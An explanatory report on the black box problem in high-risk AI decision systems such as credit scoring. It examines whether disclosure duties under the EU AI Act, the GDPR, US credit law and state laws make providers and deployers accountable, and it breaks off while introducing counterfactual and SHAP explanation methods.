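# The black box problem in high-risk AI: does mandated disclosure of system function and training data deliver accountability?

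## Why opaque systems are hard to hold to account

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a benefit or parole. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the people who need to know how they turn inputs into outputs cannot find out. This is known as the black box problem. It matters most for high-risk systems, whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. Lawmakers have responded by requiring disclosure of how such systems work, what data went into them and why they produced a particular decision. Whether these requirements make anyone answer for a wrong decision is disputed.

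The debate involves three parties. The provider develops or commissions the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a bank or a tax office, uses it to make or support decisions. The affected person is the subject of the decision and usually has no dealings with the provider.

### How a model scores a person

Older decision software applied rules that people had written down. Machine learning derives its rules from past cases. Take a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default. It collects records of earlier loans, the training data, showing each borrower's income, debts and years in the same job, and whether the borrower repaid. In the simplest kind of model, the predicted risk depends on a weighted sum:

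z = b + (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × debt) + (w₃ × years in job)

A fixed formula then converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. Training is the search for good values of b and the weights. The computer starts with arbitrary values, predicts an outcome for every past borrower, measures how far the predictions are from what happened, adjusts each value slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Once the error stops falling, the developers stop adjusting the values. When a new applicant applies, the bank enters her figures and gets, say, a 14% risk of default. If the bank refuses anyone above 10%, it turns her down.

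Someone at the bank chose the 10% cut-off, just as someone chose to predict default rather than, for instance, financial hardship. The weights reflect whatever was in the records, including past unfairness. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) gives the example of crime prediction. If a model wrongly marks an area as high-crime, the police send more officers there and make more arrests, and those arrests become new training data that seem to confirm the error.

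Anyone can read a model with three weights. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent progress in AI, passes the inputs through many layers of weighted sums, each using the results of the one before. As Busuioc explains, a network can have hundreds of layers and millions of weights, and its intermediate quantities need not match anything a person would recognise. In such a network, income affects the score through thousands of combinations with other inputs instead of through a single weight.

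### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 article on machine learning algorithms, the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical knowledge among people outside the field, and the scale and complexity of the models. She separated them because each calls for a different remedy, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts; a disclosure law can remove only the secrecy.

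Secrecy persists because organisations choose it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, describes a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons. Organisations usually defend this secrecy by saying that the model is a trade secret or that people who understood it would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators should not take either claim at face value, since secrecy also hides bias and careless design. They propose that organisations first disclose error rates and outcomes for different groups, which would not help competitors copy the model or applicants game it. If the disparities were large, the organisation would have to justify them or disclose more.

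The gaming argument is weaker than it first appears, at least for well-designed systems. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that a customer who "games" a credit score by getting out of debt has become a better credit risk. People cannot game inputs they cannot change, such as family history. Gaming is a danger when a system relies on a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure, as when an agency treats water consumption as a sign of benefit fraud. In such cases, the better remedy may be to improve the system.

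Publishing documents does not by itself give people the technical knowledge to understand them. A law can require plain language, or send the material to a body with the skill to read it, but it cannot make applicants experts in statistics. Public bodies buy models from technical specialists and give them to caseworkers and judges, who, Busuioc notes, are also unlikely to be able to assess the assumptions behind a risk score.

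A complex model can remain opaque even after full disclosure. If a bank handed over every weight in a neural network, the recipient would still not know why the network gave the score it did. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), both the finished model and its learning process remain relatively incomprehensible even to researchers. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) similarly argues that institutions can reduce the opacity that comes from secrecy or poor documentation, but can only manage the opacity that is intrinsic to the model.

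A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring simpler models for certain uses. This would regulate design rather than disclosure, and it might reduce accuracy less than expected. Busuioc cites research on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS uses 137 features, yet simple models with two or three features predicted about as well. Busuioc and colleagues accept, however, that opaque models clearly perform better in some domains.

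It is also easy to exaggerate how much complexity hides. Cofone and Strandburg point out that an organisation can disclose the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices even when nobody can follow the model's inner workings. In the loan example, the bank could still publish its list of inputs, its error rates and its 10% cut-off.

### Accountability as a chain

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the later literature adopts this definition, which is narrower than the common use of "accountability" as a loose synonym for good conduct. For Bovens, the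 possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman without power to punish, for example, can expose a failing that parliament then acts on.

Accountability for AI systems can be treated as four steps, each depending on the one before. Information must reach a forum, the forum must understand it, the forum must judge the conduct, and a consequence must be able to follow. Opacity can block any of these steps.

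Secrecy keeps people from getting the information they need to hold a system to account. In the Wisconsin case State v. Loomis, a judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a man to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. COMPAS's developer withheld its method from both the defendant and the court as a trade secret. The state's supreme court still found no violation of his right to due process. Busuioc uses the case to show how hard it is to contest a score whose basis is secret.

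Even when a forum receives information about a system, it may not understand it, and then it tends either to ignore the system's score or to accept it on trust. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials themselves tended to accept the score on trust. The tax authority's algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and wrongly accused families suffered bankruptcy and worse. Busuioc and colleagues report that officials told people who challenged the system that they could not see its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

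Judging a system requires a standard, and its designers may have chosen one without disclosing it. When journalists at ProPublica found COMPAS biased against black defendants, its developer replied that the score was fair under a different definition. Computer scientists then showed that no realistic score can satisfy both definitions when recorded reoffending rates differ between groups. Choosing between them is a political decision, and Busuioc objects that in this case specialists debated it only after courts had begun using the score. A forum must also judge how the human official used the output, which inspecting the tool alone would not reveal. Busuioc cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which lay participants used a risk tool selectively, raising their risk predictions for black defendants and lowering them for white ones.

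Nobody can impose consequences if it is unclear whose conduct was at fault. The Netherlands Court of Auditors, quoted by Busuioc and colleagues, found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about the algorithms' quality and referred questions to the supplier. But the supplier had made no decisions about citizens. Unless the law makes either the ministry or the supplier responsible in advance, they can send an affected person back and forth.

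### Disclosure or explanation

Busuioc and colleagues argue that disclosure is a necessary first step but not enough. A forum needs reliable information before it can question anything, but it still has to do the questioning. If it never does, they consider that a failure of accountability rather than a reason to give up on transparency.

Their main worry is that "transparency" has shifted from letting outsiders see material such as minutes, datasets or code to having the organisation keep the material and describe it. They call the first a logic of disclosure and the second a logic of communication. Their precedent from outside AI is the European Central Bank, which came under pressure to be more open but resisted giving access to raw information. It redefined transparency as structuring information so that the public could understand it, which left the bank in control of what the public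 learned.

They argue that explainable AI makes the same substitution possible for black boxes. The usual technique is the post-hoc explanation, in which a second, simpler method approximates the model's behaviour. Different techniques can highlight different factors for the same decision, so whoever supplies the explanation can choose a convenient one. Some mismatch between the explanation and the model is unavoidable because, as Rudin puts it, an explanation that matched the original perfectly would be equal to the original, and nobody would need the original. An outsider without access to the model cannot tell how large the mismatch is, but the provider can say that it has explained itself and keep everything else secret.

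They found this pattern in the European Union's draft AI Act. In their reading, it let providers satisfy most duties to users with instructions and performance statistics. Market authorities could demand training data and, on a reasoned request, source code, but confidentiality rules limited what they could share. The draft also gave affected people no way to complain to those authorities. This removed what the article calls "fire alarms", the complaints, press reports and independent studies that help a regulator decide where to look. Lawmakers added a complaint route before adopting the Act in 2024, so that criticism no longer applies as written. The broader criticism still has support in *Transparency in Algorithmic Governance*, a later legal analysis that describes the Act's approach as predominantly technical and market-driven.

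The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, a claim that Busuioc and colleagues quote in order to disagree. The history of COMPAS gives the claim some support. ProPublica's journalists never saw the code, but they were able to compare the scores with who went on to reoffend. They could not have done this with explanations supplied by the company. Investigators need evidence not selected by the provider, and code is only one form of it.

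Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, raises a different objection, that technical disclosure empowers experts far more than citizens. She adds that the experts who interpret it for government are often the contractors who built the system. Busuioc and colleagues also expect intermediaries to interpret disclosures, but they have journalists, academics and advocacy groups in mind. How much disclosure helps citizens therefore depends largely on whether people independent of the provider get access. Pamuk grants that transparency can expose problems with an algorithm and so help citizens contest decisions, but she does not think it is enough for accountability. She argues that officials must also justify the system in terms the public can assess. Her remedy concerns the middle links of the chain, where a forum has to understand and judge what it receives.

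### What there is to disclose, and what one applicant needs to know

Debates about transparency often conflate three kinds of disclosure. System disclosure describes how a system works in general: its purpose, inputs, logic, accuracy and limits. Training data disclosure provides information about, or access to, the records developers used to build the model. An individual explanation gives the reasons for one decision about one person.

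An organisation can provide any of these without the others. A distinction made by the philosopher Anders Søgaard, and reported in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), helps to show why. Not knowing why a model gives a certain output for a certain input is different from not knowing why the training data gave the model's parameters their values. A bank might show that an applicant's debts raised her score without knowing which past borrowers caused the model to treat debt that way. It could also publish its entire training set without helping her understand her own case.

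Suppose, then, that the bank refuses this applicant. She may want to ask four things:

1. What data about me did the bank use? She needs the list of inputs and the values the bank held for her. Complexity is no obstacle here. If the bank has recorded someone else's debt under her name, this is how she would discover it.
2. Why did the bank refuse me? This calls for an individual explanation, and complexity gets in the way, because the reason may be spread across thousands of interactions between inputs.
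3. Was the refusal wrong? Even a perfectly accurate reason does not settle this. The bank may have used false data, or applied a rule that the law forbids, or simply predicted badly. Bad prediction is especially hard to prove in her case, since she never receives the loan and so never gets the chance to repay it.
4. Who answers for it? The provider built the model, while the bank bought it and set the cut-off. Disclosure can establish who did what, but she still needs a court, regulator or ombudsman able to act on the answer.

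Most explanation methods address only why a bank refused an applicant. Pamuk lists five things a decision-maker could be asked to justify: the individual result, the decision rule, the choice of what to optimise, the quality of the training, and the effects on society. The two approaches she examines, disclosing how the model works and telling applicants what they would have to change to succeed, concentrate on the individual result and the rule. Neither helps much if an applicant thinks the bank is predicting the wrong thing.

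Opacity also makes privacy harder to protect. European data protection law gives people the right to see data about themselves and, in some circumstances, to have it erased, but they cannot enforce these rights if they cannot see how their data is used. Müller argues that they also cannot give informed consent to processing that nobody has been able to describe to them. Analysts who do not know what their own system does cannot guarantee anonymity, and a trained model can sometimes leak details of the records it was trained on.

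## What current law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

Legal texts set out who has a right to which information, from whom, and from what date. They are poor evidence of whether anyone uses that right or whether the information helps.

In the European Union, two laws matter most. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate lifts and toys. The provider must document the product and check it before selling it, and national authorities police the market. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives rights to the people whose data an organisation processes. The United States has no federal equivalent of either, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and some states have added their own rules.

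### When the AI Act's duties begin

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as scoring creditworthiness, filtering job applications, deciding on public benefits or estimating whether someone will reoffend.

The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not software that detects financial fraud. A provider can also take its own system out of the high-risk category by concluding that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, gives the example of a tool that puts the contents of CVs into a searchable database for recruiters.

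The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay gives time to put the necessary standards and support measures in place. CMS adds that governments were still setting up their national authorities. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

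| Duty | Who receives the information | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Art. 10) | Nobody directly; regulators can check it | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11, Annex IV) | National authorities and product certifiers | Same two dates |
| Logs (Art. 12) | The provider or deployer, whichever controls them | Same two dates |
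| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Deployers | Same two dates |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Art. 26(11)) | Affected people | 2 December 2027 |
| Registration in an EU database (Art. 49) | The public, with exceptions such as policing and migration | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Access to documents, data sets and source code (Art. 74) | Market surveillance authorities | 2 August 2026, but of little use until the high-risk rules start |
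| Explanation of an individual decision (Art. 86) | Affected people who ask | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Summary of training content for general-purpose models (Art. 53(1)(d)) | The public | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

These dates matter mainly for new systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before its date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus moved that cut-off along with the deadlines, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also notes. CMS tells businesses that selling a single unit before the deadline lets them keep distributing the same system under the old regime, and calls this a "strategically valuable opportunity". A credit model launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without any of the high-risk duties. Providers and deployers of systems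 intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

### What the provider must write down

Article 10 sets standards for the data used to train, tune and test a model. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must consider where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, what the data are supposed to measure, and which gaps or biases could lead to discrimination. In the loan example, the provider would have to ask whether records of past borrowers contain enough information about the kinds of people the bank used to turn away.

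Article 10 requires the provider to work carefully, but it does not oblige the provider to show the data, or the results of its checks, to applicants or the public.

The written record goes into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. The provider must set out the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and the trade-offs it made. For training data, the provider must describe provenance, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning. It must also include signed and dated test reports, and accuracy figures for the groups on whom the system will be used. If the provider completes the file honestly, a reader could use it to answer several questions that an explanation to one applicant leaves out, such as whether the bank is predicting the right thing.

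The file goes to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. For most Annex III uses, including credit, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to read the file before the system goes on sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to firms somewhat above the usual small-business threshold.

An applicant who wants to dispute a decision also depends on records of her own case. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The Act doesn't specify that a credit model's log must include the applicant's inputs, her score or the version of the model that produced it. Banks keep their logs under financial services law. Other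 deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, so the logs may be gone by the time someone learns that a system judged her.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances in which it could cause harm. Several of the more revealing items are required only conditionally: training data and performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and the system's capacity to help explain its output "where applicable".

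That last qualification is a weak point because the deployer owes the affected person an explanation but may have bought a model that has no explanation feature. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, so a provider would struggle to justify selling a wholly unintelligible system. But a bank can know that a score of 14 means a 14% risk of default, and use the score properly, without knowing why a particular applicant received it.

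### What the public and affected people learn

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, a decision about them. The duty covers only that fact, not the system's inputs, logic or score. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. Separate rules govern notice in law enforcement.

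Providers must register themselves and their Annex III systems in a public database, and public authorities must also register that they use one. Private deployers do not have to register, so a journalist could find a credit-scoring product in the database without learning which banks rely on it. Police, migration and border systems are registered in a closed section that only the Commission and certain authorities can read. That section includes systems that police use to score people's risk of reoffending, so the public cannot see the entries for one of the most disputed uses of AI.

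It is also unclear when registration becomes mandatory, because Article 49 itself was not postponed but the provisions requiring providers and public deployers to comply with it were. CMS treats registration as postponed, which is the sensible reading because the rules on which systems are high-risk do not yet apply.

Providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules must still register them. The preamble to the Omnibus, published by the Council of the EU (2026), calls this registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the Omnibus also shortened the registration form. According to CMS, providers no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption or the countries where they offer the system. They must keep the full assessment and give it to an authority on request. An outside group can therefore see that a provider has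 exempted a recruitment tool, but it must persuade a regulator to help it learn why.

### What regulators can open

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, have the widest access. For a bank's credit system, the authority will usually be the financial supervisor. Article 74 gives these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their tasks. They can get this access remotely, through a technical connection to the provider's systems.

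Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and have exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Requiring those tests first makes some sense because, as the history of COMPAS suggests, people can often learn more from a system's outcomes than from its code. Authorities may not have the staff to use these powers.

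Article 27 requires some deployers to assess an Annex III system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and to notify the authority of the results. These deployers are public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score individuals, and life and health insurers. The assessment must list the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, and the arrangements for complaints. Article 27 does not require deployers to publish the results.

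The Omnibus changed how equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain information. Article 77 used to let them request documentation themselves, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. They must now ask that authority, which has to grant access and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer. This could help a small equality body that would struggle to press a large company, but it also adds an intermediary, and the Act sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". If the documents don't show whether there was an infringement, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

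Article 78 imposes a duty of confidentiality on everyone involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and continuing investigations. A supervisor that found a flaw in the bank's training data could order the provider to fix it, but could not simply pass the data to the woman whose loan the bank refused.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask for an explanation if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played and of the main elements of the decision. Safety systems in critical infrastructure are exempt.

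The Commission's draft of the AI Act did not include the right to an explanation now in Article 86. The European Parliament added it in 2023, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The opinion describes this as the only individual right in the strict sense in the Act.

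They also show that the right's reach is uncertain. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an output, while the preamble refers to decisions based predominantly on one. In their view, the right should cover any use that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the outcome, because otherwise it would add nothing to the GDPR. On this reading, a bank could not avoid explaining its refusals by having an employee sign off on each one.

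The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the EU AI Act's third chapter, which include the duty to tell people about the system. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the right has applied since 2 August 2026, and an online edition of the Act's *Article 86* gives the same date. On paper, people gained a right to ask about a high-risk system sixteen months before deployers must tell them that such a system is being used.

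The right in Article 86 can do very little in practice before December 2027. It concerns "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, does not apply yet. Discussing a related point before the Omnibus, Wendehorst and Dorffner report the prevailing view that a system must qualify as high-risk under Article 6 and that being listed in the annex is not enough. This weakens the argument that the right can take effect without Article 6 because Article 86 refers directly to the list, which was not postponed.

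The rule on older systems is a further obstacle because, as worded, it exempts high-risk systems on the market before the cut-off from the whole regulation, not only the third chapter. That includes every system judging people today. CMS describes the exemption as relief from the third chapter's obligations, which leaves some room to argue that Article 86 still applies. An applicant cannot count on winning that argument, and for now the GDPR is her better route.

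The right to an explanation is also more weakly enforced than the notice duty. A deployer that fails to tell people about the system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the Act sets no such fine for refusing an explanation. Member states must still provide effective penalties, but these may be warnings. The Omnibus has since allowed fines for breaching any applicable provision, but only for the limited set of systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. Financial institutions' systems remain under national supervisors.

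A claim for damages would not be easy either. In Wendehorst and Dorffner's example of a credit check under Austrian law, a consumer seeking compensation for financial loss would have to prove that the lender failed to explain, that the failure stopped her from challenging the decision, and that the challenge would have succeeded. She needed the missing explanation to prove the third point. Austria's cheap consumer conciliation scheme probably won't help, because it requires a contract between the parties, and a refused applicant doesn't have one. Wendehorst and Dorffner recommend extending the scheme to cases in which no contract followed.

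### The public summary of training data

Only one provision in the Act makes information about training data public. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The duty also covers models released under open-source licences, although the Act exempts most of them from other documentation duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply.

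The summary has little to do with most high-risk decisions. A credit model trained on a bank's loan records is not a general-purpose model, so nobody has to publish anything about those records. If a company builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a general-purpose model, the public can read about the text used to train the underlying model, but not about the past hiring decisions used to train the tool, which are the more likely source of discrimination.

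### What the GDPR adds

An organisation that makes fully automated decisions about people must tell them so when it collects their data (GDPR Article 13), or within a set time if it obtained the data elsewhere (Article 14). It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, and lets anyone get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them.

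Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. In *Right to explanation*, Radtke interprets this as entitling people in most cases to a new decision by a human.

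Lawyers disagreed for years about which organisation owed these duties when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, and about whether "the logic involved" meant the logic of the system in general or of the particular decision. The EU's Court of Justice has answered both questions.

The first ruling came in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its methods, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

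The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could get no explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The ruling is important for accountability because it puts the duty on the organisation that holds the information. Wendehorst and Dorffner think it removed much of the need for a separate right in the AI Act. But the ruling can still be avoided, because a bank can say that the score was only one consideration among several, and an outsider will find that hard to disprove.

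### What counts as an explanation: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025, the court considered what an explanation must contain (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient. When she asked for the reasons, she received information indicating a good score, which she could not reconcile with the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy to withhold more.

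The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. As Radtke explains, Article 15 therefore requires a more specific explanation than the general notice under Articles 13 and 14. People need this explanation to exercise their other rights, above all the right to contest the decision.

The GDPR requires the information to be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot satisfy the duty by handing over the algorithm, a mathematical formula or a step-by-step account of everything the computer did. The court suggested instead telling the person how far a change in her data would have altered the result. An example of such a counterfactual explanation is "with €3,000 less debt, you would have passed".

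Radtke cautions that the suggestion to use counterfactuals should be read in the context of the case, in which an apparently good score had led to a refusal, but he expects companies to use them more widely. Companies have a reason to like counterfactuals, because they reveal little about the rest of the model. A counterfactual also treats the decision rule as given, so it may show the applicant how to pass next time without helping her show that the refusal was wrong.

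The court ruled that a company may not withhold an explanation merely by invoking trade secrecy, and that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The applicant does not automatically get to see the secret, because the company must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much she may see. Radtke mentions closed proceedings, in which the judge examines the algorithm without showing it to the other party.

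This procedure is the strongest means in current EU law of holding a company accountable while keeping its information secret. It lets a neutral body check whether an explanation matches what the company did, provided the body can understand the material. But the procedure starts only when there is a dispute, and the amount at stake in a €10 phone contract will rarely justify one.

### How national courts and credit law fill in the details

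National authorities had begun addressing these problems before the Court of Justice ruled. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a study from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It groups the difficulties by whether they concern the scope of the right, what an explanation should contain, or how to balance competing interests. It argues that the AI Act's right to an explanation leaves many of the same questions open, so older GDPR cases will guide how it is interpreted.

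A Dutch case shows that whether a decision falls under Article 22 can determine whether a company must explain it. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and maintained that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role was little more than a symbolic act. That brought the decisions under Article 22, and the court ordered Uber to explain them. The drivers succeeded because the judges examined what the reviewers had actually done instead of accepting Uber's description of its process.

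EU lawmakers have largely removed this obstacle for consumer loans. Member states have had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026, and it covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 other than mortgages. Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

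This directive is better for the refused applicant than Article 86 in two respects. It does not depend on the AI Act's high-risk rules, which have yet to start, and it links the explanation to a review of her case. But the lender reviews its own decision, so the review is not guaranteed to be independent. And she can rely on the directive against a private lender only once her country has put it into national law.

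Radtke thinks the GDPR already covers most of what Article 86 offers. Since Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, it may mainly add an explanation of the system's role, such as how several AI systems interacted. That could still matter to someone suing over a defective product.

### The United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant, generally within 30 days, and either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must be the principal ones and reflect factors the lender actually considered or scored. These requirements also apply to lenders that use complex models.

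The notice can still give very little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It adds that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. Unlike a European counterfactual, the American notice doesn't have to tell her what change would have altered the result. If the lender used a credit report, a separate federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute errors. If her file contains someone else's debt, this may be more useful to her than a detailed account of the model.

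Colorado's 2024 AI law, as written, went further. It covered important decisions in areas such as lending, employment, housing and health care. It required developers to give deployers documentation that included a high-level summary of the training data. Deployers had to tell anyone who was refused the principal reasons, how far the system had contributed, and what kinds of data it had used and from where. That person could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. Before it took effect, legislators moved the start from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for a rewrite. The 2024 text therefore shows what legislators were willing to require, but it may not reflect what people in Colorado can now demand.

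California has two sets of rules on disclosure. One set, regulations its privacy agency finalized in September 2025, covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use this technology must notify people in advance, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request the technology's logic and how they used its output to reach a decision about the person. The regulations protect trade secrets. They also have a large gap in their coverage of credit, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

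Training data falls under a separate California statute, AB 2013, in application since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content, must post documentation about their training data on their websites. The statute asks for a high-level summary of the data sets, including:

- their sources or owners, and approximate size;
- whether they contain personal information or material under copyright;
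- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- when the data were collected and how the developer cleaned them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Compliance with AB 2013 has varied, and the AI company xAI has challenged the statute in court. Like the EU's summary requirement for general-purpose models, the statute applies to systems that generate text and images, but does not require disclosure of the loan records behind an ordinary credit score.

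### Data for the regulator, reasons for the applicant

Suppose the refused applicant suspects that the bank's model learned a bias against people from her neighbourhood. Testing this would require the training records, the model's results for many applicants and the details of her case. European law splits access to such information among different parties. The supervisor can access the training data, the provider holds the design file, and the bank has instructions that might not mention the data. The applicant can get her own data and an explanation of her own refusal, but neither shows how the model treats her neighbours.

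Colorado's original law also made this division, giving deployers summaries of training data and consumers reasons for decisions. American credit notices don't cover training data. AB 2013 and Article 53 do give the public information about training data, but for models mostly used for purposes other than loan decisions.

There are defensible reasons for this arrangement. Training records contain other people's debts and incomes, and a regulator can examine them without publishing them. Applicants would seldom have the time or skill to analyse them anyway. The drawback is that a person with a reason to complain lacks the evidence, and the regulator who could obtain it may not know there is anything to look for.

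Article 85 of the AI Act connects the two by letting anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt whether this deserves to be called a remedy. The authority can order the provider to correct the model or withdraw it from the market, but the Act gives it no express power to make the bank reconsider a loan. The applicant has to seek that from the bank or a court, with whatever explanation she has obtained.

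## What theory shows about explaining a single decision

An applicant who obtains an explanation still has to turn it into a reason for the bank to change its decision. Her ability to do so depends partly on the method that produced the explanation. Researchers have proved several results about what the common methods can establish. These proofs cover every model that meets their assumptions, but they cannot show how many lenders use such models.

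### Four ways to explain a score

Four methods recur in this research. Each treats the model as a function f that turns an applicant's data x into a score f(x), and examines how the score changes when the data change, which doesn't require understanding the model's weights.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the applicant's data that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who cannot get a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who minimises

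λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score she needs and d measures how far x′ is from her real data. The computer raises λ until f(x′) comes close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, reflects how much input k normally varies between people. Dividing by it puts income and years of employment on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

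The explanation a person receives can depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With a cruder distance, the main change for one student was raising a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the formula above, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

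Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the best-known version, SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in a set S take the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other people. With d inputs in total, the contribution of input j is

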